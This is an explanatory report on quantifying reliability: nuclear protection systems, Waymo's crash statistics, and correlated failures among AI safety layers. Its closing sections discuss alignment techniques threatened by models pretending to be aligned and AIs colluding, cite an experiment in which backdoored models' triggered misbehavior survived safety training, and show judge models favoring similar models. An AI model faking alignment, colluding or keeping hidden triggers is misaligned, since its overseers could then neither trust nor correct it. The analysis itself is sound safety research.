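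ONR cites *Conservative bounds for the pfd* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013), which starts from an assessor's confidence that two channels fail together no more often than they would if they were independent. That confidence must be very high to support a claim close to the product of the channels' failure probabilities. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, which makes the product 10^-8, and the assessor is 99 percent confident. If the assessor is wrong, one channel might fail whenever the other does. That 1 percent chance of being wrong could add as much as 10^-6 to the pair's failure probability, a hundred times the product.

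ONR is now revising the broader principles on which the guide depends. It consulted on a draft until 18 September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), refers to "programmable" instead of "computer-based" systems. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) explains that the change recognises chips with programmable logic as well as ordinary software. The draft would also let designers use diverse systems to reduce the reliability required of each one. Designers would have to demonstrate that the systems do not share systematic faults, for example because they use different technologies. The draft principle on programmable systems gives no numerical limit. That limit is in the inspectors' guide, which is also due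 for review in December.

### The beta factor

Analysts of redundant equipment often allow for common-cause failures with a percentage instead of a fixed limit. The beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's failures that they assume will disable the other channels too. If two similar channels each fail with probability p, the pair fails with probability

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

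With p = 10^-4 and β = 5 percent, the first term is 5 × 10^-6 and the second is about 9 × 10^-9. The pair therefore fails about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently (10^-8). Adding a third channel with the same weakness would nearly eliminate the second term but leave the first unchanged. The draft principles also state that common-cause failure limits a system's reliability however many redundant channels it has.

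For two equally reliable channels that rarely fail, β is nearly equal to the failure correlation φ. It is easier to choose β for machinery than for software. Pumps, valves and diesel generators have decades of records from many plants, so analysts can count how often several failed together. For electronics, engineers often use a checklist such as the one in IEC 61508, which gives points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training, and converts the score into a β between 0.5 and 10 percent. With p = 10^-4, that range gives a joint failure probability from about 5 × 10^-7 to 10^-5.

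The checklist covers only hardware failures. Two copies of a program share every software fault, so β is 100 percent for software failures. For separately written programs, β varies greatly from pair to pair. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, an average pair failed together roughly 2 percent as often as an average program failed, yet program 20 failed every time program 8 did. An analyst who used the average for that pair would have underestimated β by a factor of about fifty.

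Testing cannot confirm the chosen value of β when failures are rare, because testers have to see many failures to estimate what share of them affects both channels. Suppose the two channels with p = 10^-4 and β = 5 percent go through 46,000 tests together. Each channel should fail four or five times, and there is a 79 percent chance that they never fail together. By the rule of three, showing that β is below 5 percent takes about 60 failures of one channel, with the other channel working each time. Seeing that many failures would take about 600,000 tests, as many as it would take to support a joint failure probability of 5 × 10^-6 by testing the pair directly. The beta factor therefore reduces the testing needed only if its value comes from other evidence.

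### A complex channel and one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid having to estimate how strongly two channels' failures are related. Their idea came from Sizewell B's secondary system, which was simple enough that an assessor might believe its design had no dangerous fault. For such a channel, they use the probability of perfection rather than how often it fails. This is the probability that the channel contains no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure, so a channel can depart from a minor detail of its specification and still count as perfect.

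Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does. The pair's failure probability is then at most

P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

The first factor is A's own failure probability. Whether B has a fault was settled when engineers finished building it and does not change from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about which demand has just arrived or whether A will fail on it.

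Learning that B has just failed, by contrast, would suggest that the demand is a hard one. In the earlier example, in which 1 percent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1, one program's failure raises the other's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.1. Learning only that one program has a fault somewhere leaves the other's failure probability at 0.001. An assessor can therefore multiply A's failure probability by B's probability of imperfection, but not by B's failure probability.

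Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the method to missed deadlines. Their channel A runs all the software, and engineers estimate its longest running times from measurements. Channel B runs only the critical tasks, on a restricted design, and engineers calculate an upper bound on each task's running time from the code and a model of the processor. If the bounds are right and all the tasks fit into the schedule, B never misses a deadline. That claim is much easier to believe than a claim that B always gives the right answer. But if the deadlines are too long for safe control, the system will be unsafe even if both channels meet them.

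A second channel can also act when it shouldn't. Since either channel can shut the reactor down, adding B adds its false alarms to A's. ONR treats such unnecessary actions as events that could start an accident. Littlewood and Rushby therefore extend the claim of perfection to cover false alarms.

### Uncertainty about the two numbers

The multiplication is valid if the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor is uncertain about both, and something that makes one worse may make the other worse too. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the engineers understood the requirements, in which case A fails with probability 10^-4 and B has a 10^-3 chance of being imperfect. If the engineers misunderstood them, the figures are 0.01 and 0.1. The averages are about 0.0011 for A and 0.011 for B, and their product is 1.2 × 10^-5. But the expected value of the bound is about 10^-4,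 more than eight times higher, because the bad values occur together.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by separating out the doubts that apply to both channels. They let C be the probability of a shared problem so serious that both channels are certain to fail. The bound becomes approximately

C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A is the assessor's failure probability for the complex channel and P_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

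They argue that only shared causes justify linking beliefs about the two channels. An assessor who sees A perform poorly on some class of demands need not lose confidence in B, because a proof about B covers all demands equally. This argument is convincing if the proof is machine-checked, but weaker if the evidence for B comes from human review, since reviewers may find the same demands difficult.

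C has to cover problems like the fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely. The healthier of two computers was supposed to control the fuel pumps, but the one chosen as healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system used it only if both computers had failed. The designers' mistake about how to judge a computer's health therefore defeated both the pump control and the independent warning.

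Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10^-5 for C, in line with a British nuclear limit on claims about common-cause failure. With P_A at 10^-3 and P_B at 10^-2, the total is 2 × 10^-5. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that explains the method to engineers, uses 10^-3 for both and gets about 1.1 × 10^-5. So a tenfold reduction in P_B cuts the total by slightly less than half, and lowering both P_A and P_B to 10^-4 would reduce it only to 1.001 × 10^-5.

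With these cautious figures, the method falls short of Sizewell B's 10^-7 by a factor of about 100. Littlewood and Rushby think 10^-7 could be plausible for genuine common causes alone, but they chose the larger value to cover any connection between the assessor's beliefs as well. They leave open whether their method is too pessimistic or people should distrust such strict requirements.

They also describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo that needs no independence between the beliefs. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 percent confident that A fails with probability below 10^-4, and 90 percent confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10^-4, the assessor can be at least 85 percent confident that the pair fails with probability below 10^-8 per demand. This bound is much lower than 10^-5, but the rule sets no limit in the remaining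 15 percent of cases. If the pair's failure probability were 10^-3 in those cases, its average over all cases would be about 1.5 × 10^-4.

### Where a probability of perfection could come from

One way to define the probability that a program has no dangerous fault is as the fraction of such programs among many written for the same task by the same methods. Nobody has such a collection to count. By the rule for judging development methods, reducing the chance of imperfection to 10^-4 would take 9,998 earlier programs known to be perfect.

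Assessors must therefore rely on evidence about the program itself, such as a simple design, careful analysis and tests without failures. A single dangerous failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the whole channel. Tests without failures support the claim, but they are evidence only against faults that cause failures often enough to appear in testing. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B from 10^-2 to 10^-4 credible, but acknowledge that no one has experience of assessing such probabilities.

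Littlewood and Strigini think most good engineering practice provides evidence for perfection. Reviews and proofs are meant to remove faults or show that none exist. They don't show whether a program fails once in 10,000 demands or once in 1,000. Converting a list of recommended practices into a failure rate, as some safety standards do, therefore confuses how reliable a system is with how sure anyone can be about it.

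Littlewood and Rushby suggest that approved aircraft software is best understood this way too. Its failure rate is at most the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by the failure rate it would have if it were imperfect. A one in 10,000 chance of imperfection and a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour if imperfect would give 10^-9 per hour. Engineers could test for 10^-5 per hour, so nearly all the difficulty would be in justifying the one in 10,000 chance. The 10^-9 figure is also an average over very uneven risks. If the program were imperfect, a fleet that flew 100 million hours could expect about 1,000 failures.

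### Formal proof as evidence

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies a precisely written specification. It covers every input that the specification describes, including those that testers would never try, so it is the most natural evidence for perfection. Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless raised two objections in 1993.

Their first concern was that proofs can contain errors, whether people or software produce them. An assessor could try to estimate the probability that a proof is wrong, but the estimate would be hard to justify. Finding an error in the proof also would not show how often the program fails, which could be almost never or very often. They expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly.

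Littlewood and Strigini considered the second objection more fundamental. A proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may not match reality. Software has no safety margin that could absorb the difference. They thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem for which it did.

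Proving that software is correct has since come to require much less human labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

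If engineers prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, they have ruled out a serious kind of fault, but only for inputs up to that size. A program with no memory errors can still calculate the wrong temperature and fail to shut a reactor down.

Littlewood and Strigini found no statistics on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. Long-term records could supply them. If engineers closely monitored 300 proved programs over many years of use and found no violation of what they had proved, the rule of three would put the rate of false results below 1 percent. That would give some support for a P_B of around 10^-2 for a similar property of a similar program. Supporting a P_B of 10^-4 in the same way would take about 30,000 programs.

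A reactor's backup channel suits this approach because engineers can state precisely what it must do, such as send a shutdown signal within a certain time if the pressure exceeds a certain value. Nobody can specify a language model's general behavior so exactly. No formal definition of a harmful answer or bad advice covers every conversation, so there is no complete specification to prove the model against. Today's general-purpose models are also known to make serious mistakes, so their probability of imperfection is effectively 1. Using such a model as channel B makes the bound P_A × 1, the same as for channel A alone. The second model may still prevent many failures, but the bound does not reflect this.

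A small program that restricts what a model can do is a better candidate. Suppose a language model handles payments and a separate gate blocks any above a fixed amount. Engineers could specify the gate exactly and try to prove that no larger payment can get through. If the model attempts a forbidden payment once in 1,000 requests and the gate has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the probability that a forbidden payment gets through is at most 10^-5 per request, plus an allowance for problems that affect both, such as a way of sending money that bypasses the gate. No such gate could reliably block bad medical advice, because nobody can write down exactly what it should block.

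## Self-driving cars and the evidence from road miles

Self-driving cars rely on learned models that nobody can specify completely, so engineers can't prove them safe as they might a simple reactor channel. But the cars can build up a long driving record. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which is enough to test how far road experience can replace proof.

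### How many miles a claim takes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers. It used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, this is about 2.7 × 10^-7 deaths per hour, which is close to the threshold for ultra-high reliability but about 270 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

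Their best-known figure applies the rule of three to miles instead of tests. At 1.09 × 10^-8 deaths per mile, the exact calculation gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10^-8) = 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The fleet would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to drive the required distance, provided that nobody died. They also calculated the distances needed for more demanding claims and for less severe events.

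| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the number of events needed. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96 events, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the third row, the formula is

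n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))²,

where H is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate. The 0.842 gives the cars an 80 percent chance of passing the test. Without it the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but cars that really are 20 percent safer would fail half the time.

These figures are right, but the last formula is inaccurate for much safer cars because it treats the number of deaths as following a normal curve, which is reasonable only when there are at least a few dozen. For cars that are 90 percent safer than human drivers, it gives 70 million miles, less than the 275 million needed when nobody dies. An exact calculation shows that 435 million miles with no more than one death would be enough to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, and cars that are 90 percent safer have a 92 percent chance of doing this. Driving that far would still take the 100 test cars 20 years, but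 it is a small fraction of the 11 billion miles needed to detect a 20 percent improvement.

### What Waymo's record supports

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, later reported driving over 4 million miles a week, roughly ten times as much as RAND's hypothetical fleet. Waymo could drive this much because its taxi service grows with demand, whereas a test programme only costs money. It therefore gathered this evidence after the public had started using the cars. Waymo's record does not contradict Kalra and Paddock's claim that test driving could not prove the cars safe before release.

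Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. Its percentages and differences imply the following counts through June 2026.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent |
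| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures toward the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. Its own figures come from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

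Some choices in this comparison favor Waymo, but their effects are too small to explain the results. People do not report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74 percent. The human figures also include drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, so excluding those drivers might lower the human rate of the worst crashes by less than half, while Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 19 times lower than the human rate. Waymo's rate is based on only three crashes, but even if the count were nearly nine, the upper end of the 95 percent interval, the reduction would be about 85 percent.

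Other evidence supports this. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's researchers published their method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently for 56.7 million miles, over which they found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers generally and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, though in Austin Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers.

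Waymo's record therefore supports the claim that its cars have been in far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers would have been. It doesn't yet show whether the cars also reduce deaths, because Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result and so gives no separate rate for fatal crashes. Its category of serious injury or death contains three crashes, so at most three of the crashes it counts were fatal. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the same distance.

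| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Even with no deaths, Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of RAND's figure. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed it in early July 2026. The national rate is a rough standard for city taxis because it includes fast rural roads and motorcycles. Using the right local rate could raise or lower all these distances.

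The low number of serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. Both arguments depend on the assumption that the cars' fatal mistakes will resemble those of people. Software that avoids common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving, may still have rare faults that no human driver has, and a simulation of human crashes would not reveal them.

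### Updates, new cities and shared faults

Waymo's total combines miles driven by every version of its software. The company says that separating the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and that recent versions account for most of the distance because the service has grown so fast. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. Pooling the miles is a reasonable way to estimate how many injuries the service has prevented, but a passenger tomorrow will ride with the latest version, which may have driven very few of them.

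Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat a software change as a repair and say that the evidence for an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change. Under Littlewood's cautious rule for repaired programs, the count of miles would restart with each update. The human benchmark for serious crashes in Waymo's cities is 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a new version is no worse than human drivers. The fleet drives that far in three and a half weeks. To show the same for deaths, it would have to drive for 69 weeks without a death or a software change. Waymo can therefore check each major version for serious injuries soon after release, but it would probably replace the version before learning much about its risk of deaths.

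Test drivers take over from a self-driving car far more often than it crashes, and these takeovers, called disengagements, have become rarer as the technology has improved. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) fitted reliability growth models, which forecast failures from the trend across versions, to Waymo's disengagements over 51 months. They found the models useful for planning tests but strongly advise against using them to decide whether a car is safe. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, which can also make takeovers rarer. A falling trend also doesn't guarantee that the latest update improved the car. If the update made the car much worse, the model's forecast would not change until the next failure.

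Moving to a new city changes the operational profile even if the software stays the same. In Waymo's figures, human drivers' rate of serious crashes ranges from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow. Some of the city results are also weaker evidence than they appear. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, and its website lists this as a 100 percent reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of having none.

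Adding up the miles of many cars can also hide the faults they share. People make most of their driving mistakes separately, but cars with the same software can all fail when the same conditions arise. Suppose that a particular combination of smoke and a citywide power cut occurs about once in ten years, and that a software fault then causes crashes that kill 50 people, an average of five deaths a year. Human drivers covering the fleet's 208 million miles a year would cause about 2.3 deaths at the national rate, so this fault alone would make the cars more than twice as deadly as human drivers. Yet there is a 90 percent chance that the conditions won't occur in any one year, and putting more cars on the road doesn't make them more frequent. For this kind of fault, the number of independent tests depends on how many years and cities the record covers, so hundreds of millions of miles may amount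 to very few tests.

### Stating only part of a prior

Restarting the count after each update ignores much of what an assessor knows. A new version shares most of its design with the last one, and its developers have tested it in simulation. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few assessors could justify such a prior. If they choose a curve for mathematical convenience, its shape adds assumptions they didn't intend, and these can determine the answer when failures are rare.

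Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior from the assessor, such as 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is below some value. The result is the worst one given by any complete prior that agrees with this statement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), after the assessment of Sizewell B. Experts there couldn't agree that the computerised protection system met its original target of 10^-4 failures per demand. At one stage they seemed to reason that, because they were fairly confident of 10^-4, a claim of 10^-3 was cautious enough to treat as certain. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know when such a step is justified.

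Suppose an assessor is 99 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, or 0.0005, and can say nothing more. In the worst case consistent with this, there is a 99 percent chance that the failure probability is exactly 0.0005 and a 1 percent chance that the system always fails. The expected failure probability is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495.

The 1 percent doubt accounts for nearly all of it. By the same reasoning, an assessor claiming 10^-3 without testing would need 99.91 percent confidence in 10^-4, so the informal argument at Sizewell B required far more certainty than "fairly confident" suggests.

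A few tests help a great deal. Once the system has handled 50 demands correctly, it clearly doesn't always fail, so the worst case changes. If the 1 percent doubt refers to a system that fails with probability z, the new expected failure probability is

(0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.9995^50 + 0.01 × z × (1 − z)^50) / (0.99 × 0.9995^50 + 0.01 × (1 − z)^50).

A system with a very large z would almost never pass all 50 tests, and a very small z adds little to the risk of failure. The worst value is about 0.02, at which the system would still pass all 50 tests about 36 percent of the time. Substituting this value gives a worst-case probability of failure of 0.000573, one-eighteenth of the value before the tests.

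The result never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system then passes, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. It can fall further if the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults, as an assessor might for a simple reactor channel. Giving such a probability is much harder to defend for a car that drives using machine learning.

### Applying the method to road testing

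Zhao and colleagues used this approach to revisit the RAND calculation, in which Kalra and Paddock counted only the miles driven as evidence. In a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the later paper's authors considers it more realistic to ask how much the miles add to earlier confidence, since nobody would develop such a vehicle without extensive precautions.

Zhao and colleagues suppose that a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate ε of 1.09 × 10^-10 per mile. The assessor has confidence θ, before any road testing, that it succeeded. They ask how many miles without a death would justify 95 percent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as people, with a rate below p = 1.09 × 10^-8. In the worst case, the cars either just meet the company's goal or are just worse than human drivers. After n miles without a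 death, the odds that they are safe enough are

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε)).

To be 95 percent confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90 percent confidence, or 9 to 1, needs the odds to improve about twofold, which takes 69 million miles. One who starts at 10 percent confidence needs them to improve 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

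The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the prior. An assessor who was already 95 percent confident would need no road testing, and the formula can't be used to judge whether that confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is sensible, but being 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a much stronger belief than the one the road miles are meant to establish.

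If a single death occurs and θ is 90 percent, the formula from Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.56 billion miles to support the same claim, 22 times as many as before and more than three times the 435 million from the ordinary calculation. The worst case is now that cars meeting the goal have a death rate of 10^-15 per mile, the lowest they allow. A death in such a car would be so unlikely that it would be strong evidence that the cars are worse than people. Raising the lowest allowed rate to 10^-11 reduces the requirement to about 710 million miles, so the result depends heavily on a number that an assessor might have thought unimportant.

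The same paper offers an alternative to restarting the count of miles after an update or a move to a new city. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version, or the new city, is no more dangerous than the old one. The values below are the further miles needed to claim that the new version is as safe as human drivers, after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
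|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

At Waymo's pace, a 1 percent doubt about an update would require nearly five weeks of driving without a death, and a 20 percent doubt would require about ten months. The 20 percent doubt would require more than the 69 million miles that the old version needed, because the assessor had 90 percent confidence in the old version's design but only 80 percent confidence that the new one is no worse. An extremely long record for the old version can even increase the miles required. If the old version is nearly perfect, "no worse" becomes a very strong claim, and most of the assessor's remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the new version is worse.

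Which prior is most cautious also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior giving the most cautious confidence that the death rate is below a limit can give an optimistic expected death rate, and the reverse. An assessor therefore can't rely on one prior to give cautious answers to every question.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

All these calculations treat each mile as an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop that assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If x is the overall failure probability, the chance of n successes in a row is

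(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

When λ equals x, the tests are independent and the probability of seeing no failures in n tests reduces to (1 − x)^n. When λ is larger than x, failures cluster. At λ = 0.9, they come in runs of ten on average, and a failure-free record provides only about as much evidence as a tenth as many independent tests. RAND's requirement of 275 million failure-free miles would then rise to about 2.75 billion. At λ = 1, the system either always fails or never does, so the assessor learns no more from a million tests than from one.

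An assessor doesn't know λ, and even a small suspicion that failures cluster can limit how much confidence testing provides. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that a car is safe, and sees a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe with independent failures and a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe with λ close to 1. A long clean record eliminates the first possibility but hardly counts against the second. Confidence that the car is safe can then rise to at most 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 percent, however far the car drives.

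In later work that includes tests with some failures, Salako and Zhao found that favorable results can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if that confidence started too low. Even a safe car has some small chance of failing, so an extraordinarily long record without failures begins to suggest that the car's failures cluster. In some cases, a few failures even give more confidence than none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering. Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is therefore sometimes cautious rather than dangerous. Each additional failure still greatly increases the testing required.

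Evidence from road miles also depends on the quality of the records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either let a car continue or intervene, and that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They show that if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, an assessor who tries to allow cautiously for the missing detail can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even a detailed log leaves some cases uncertain. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, judging whether it needed to brake depends on a simulation of what would have happened otherwise.

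Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal to release cars in stages, where safe driving at each stage justifies a larger release. This limits the harm from a fault that every car shares, but it slows the collection of evidence. If Waymo first gave an update to 5 percent of its cars, those cars would drive about 200,000 miles a week and need 71 weeks without a serious crash to show that they had serious crashes no more often than human drivers. They could show the same for injury crashes of any kind in about ten weeks if they had no more than three.

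## Combining language models from different makers

Cars that run the same software share its faults, so one unusual set of conditions can make many of them fail at once. AI developers try to avoid shared failures by combining safeguards that work in different ways, or by having one company's model check the work of another's. Advocates of such combinations often multiply failure probabilities, as engineers once did for separately written programs.

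### Ten safeguards and one chance in ten billion

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider a developer who uses ten safety techniques, any one of which would be enough to prevent a disaster, and each of which fails with probability 0.1. If the techniques fail independently, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or 10^-10. If they all fail under the same conditions, that probability is still 0.1, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

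Dung and Mai examined seven techniques to see which case is closer to the truth. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favors the highly rated ones. A variant uses AI raters. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the internal activity that accompanies a concept such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger model on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

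They checked each technique against seven conditions that might make it fail. In the table below, "yes" means they judged that the condition threatens the technique.

| Technique | Safety costs too much | Sudden jumps in capability | Models pretend to be aligned | AIs collude | Narrow training causes broad misbehavior | Checking is as hard as doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
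| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

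Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit current training methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Dangerous generalization, in which a model behaves well in training and badly in new situations, threatens six of the seven techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only that weakness, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two. They knew of no leading general-purpose model trained by debate.

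The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and some of the verdicts are debatable. For example, its table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while its text says the technique may be prone to both. Techniques that share a weakness also don't always fail together. Suppose dangerous generalization has a one in ten chance of occurring and, if it does occur, each of the ten techniques fails half the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail is then about 0.1 × 0.5^10, or 10^-4. That is about 500 times lower than the 5 percent chance that a single technique fails, but about a million times higher than 10^-10.

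The case for layered safety doesn't depend on the lower figure. Dung and Mai favor the approach and name Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda among its other supporters. No known technique is reliable enough alone, and each extra layer reduces the risk unless it fails every time the others do. Developers can also keep a technique in reserve, such as a training method that makes models less likely to resist shutdown, and switch to it if needed. These are good reasons to use layers, but they don't support any particular failure probability.

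An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Dung and Mai, also gives direct evidence that layers can fail together. It used models with a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Human feedback, training on well-behaved examples and training against attacks did not remove the behavior, even in combination.

### Counting shared mistakes

Several layers in such a system may have one model check another, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. Researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes by giving them questions with known answers. The results depend on what the researchers count as a shared mistake and how many shared mistakes they would expect by chance.

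*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong option. The data come from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, has 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Helm, has 71 models and 14,042 questions. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but they matched 60 percent of the time. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, and models matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice.

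Models can easily pick the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because question writers deliberately include wrong options that look right. A tempting one will attract models that have nothing else in common. Such a match does as much harm to a system that relies on two models as a match caused by shared training data. But because these matches count toward the 60 percent, that figure can't be read as a measure of how alike the models are. It also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong.

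*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how similar two models are that adjusts for their accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 81 percent of them by chance, because both are usually right. If they actually agree on 90 percent, they score 0.46, meaning that their agreement is 46 percent of the way from chance to complete agreement. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement. The measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that were nearly undecided between the same answers count as similar even if their final choices differ.

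With this measure, Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves, and that a weaker model's supervision helps a stronger one less when the two are alike. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of models better than the judge.

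Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, included tempting answers in their baseline. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times each. They took all the cases in which at least one model of a pair was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Cases with only one wrong model stay in the total because there the second model exposes the first one's mistake. For models with error rates p1 and p2, chance predicts a share of

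p1p2/(p1 + p2 − p1p2) × h,

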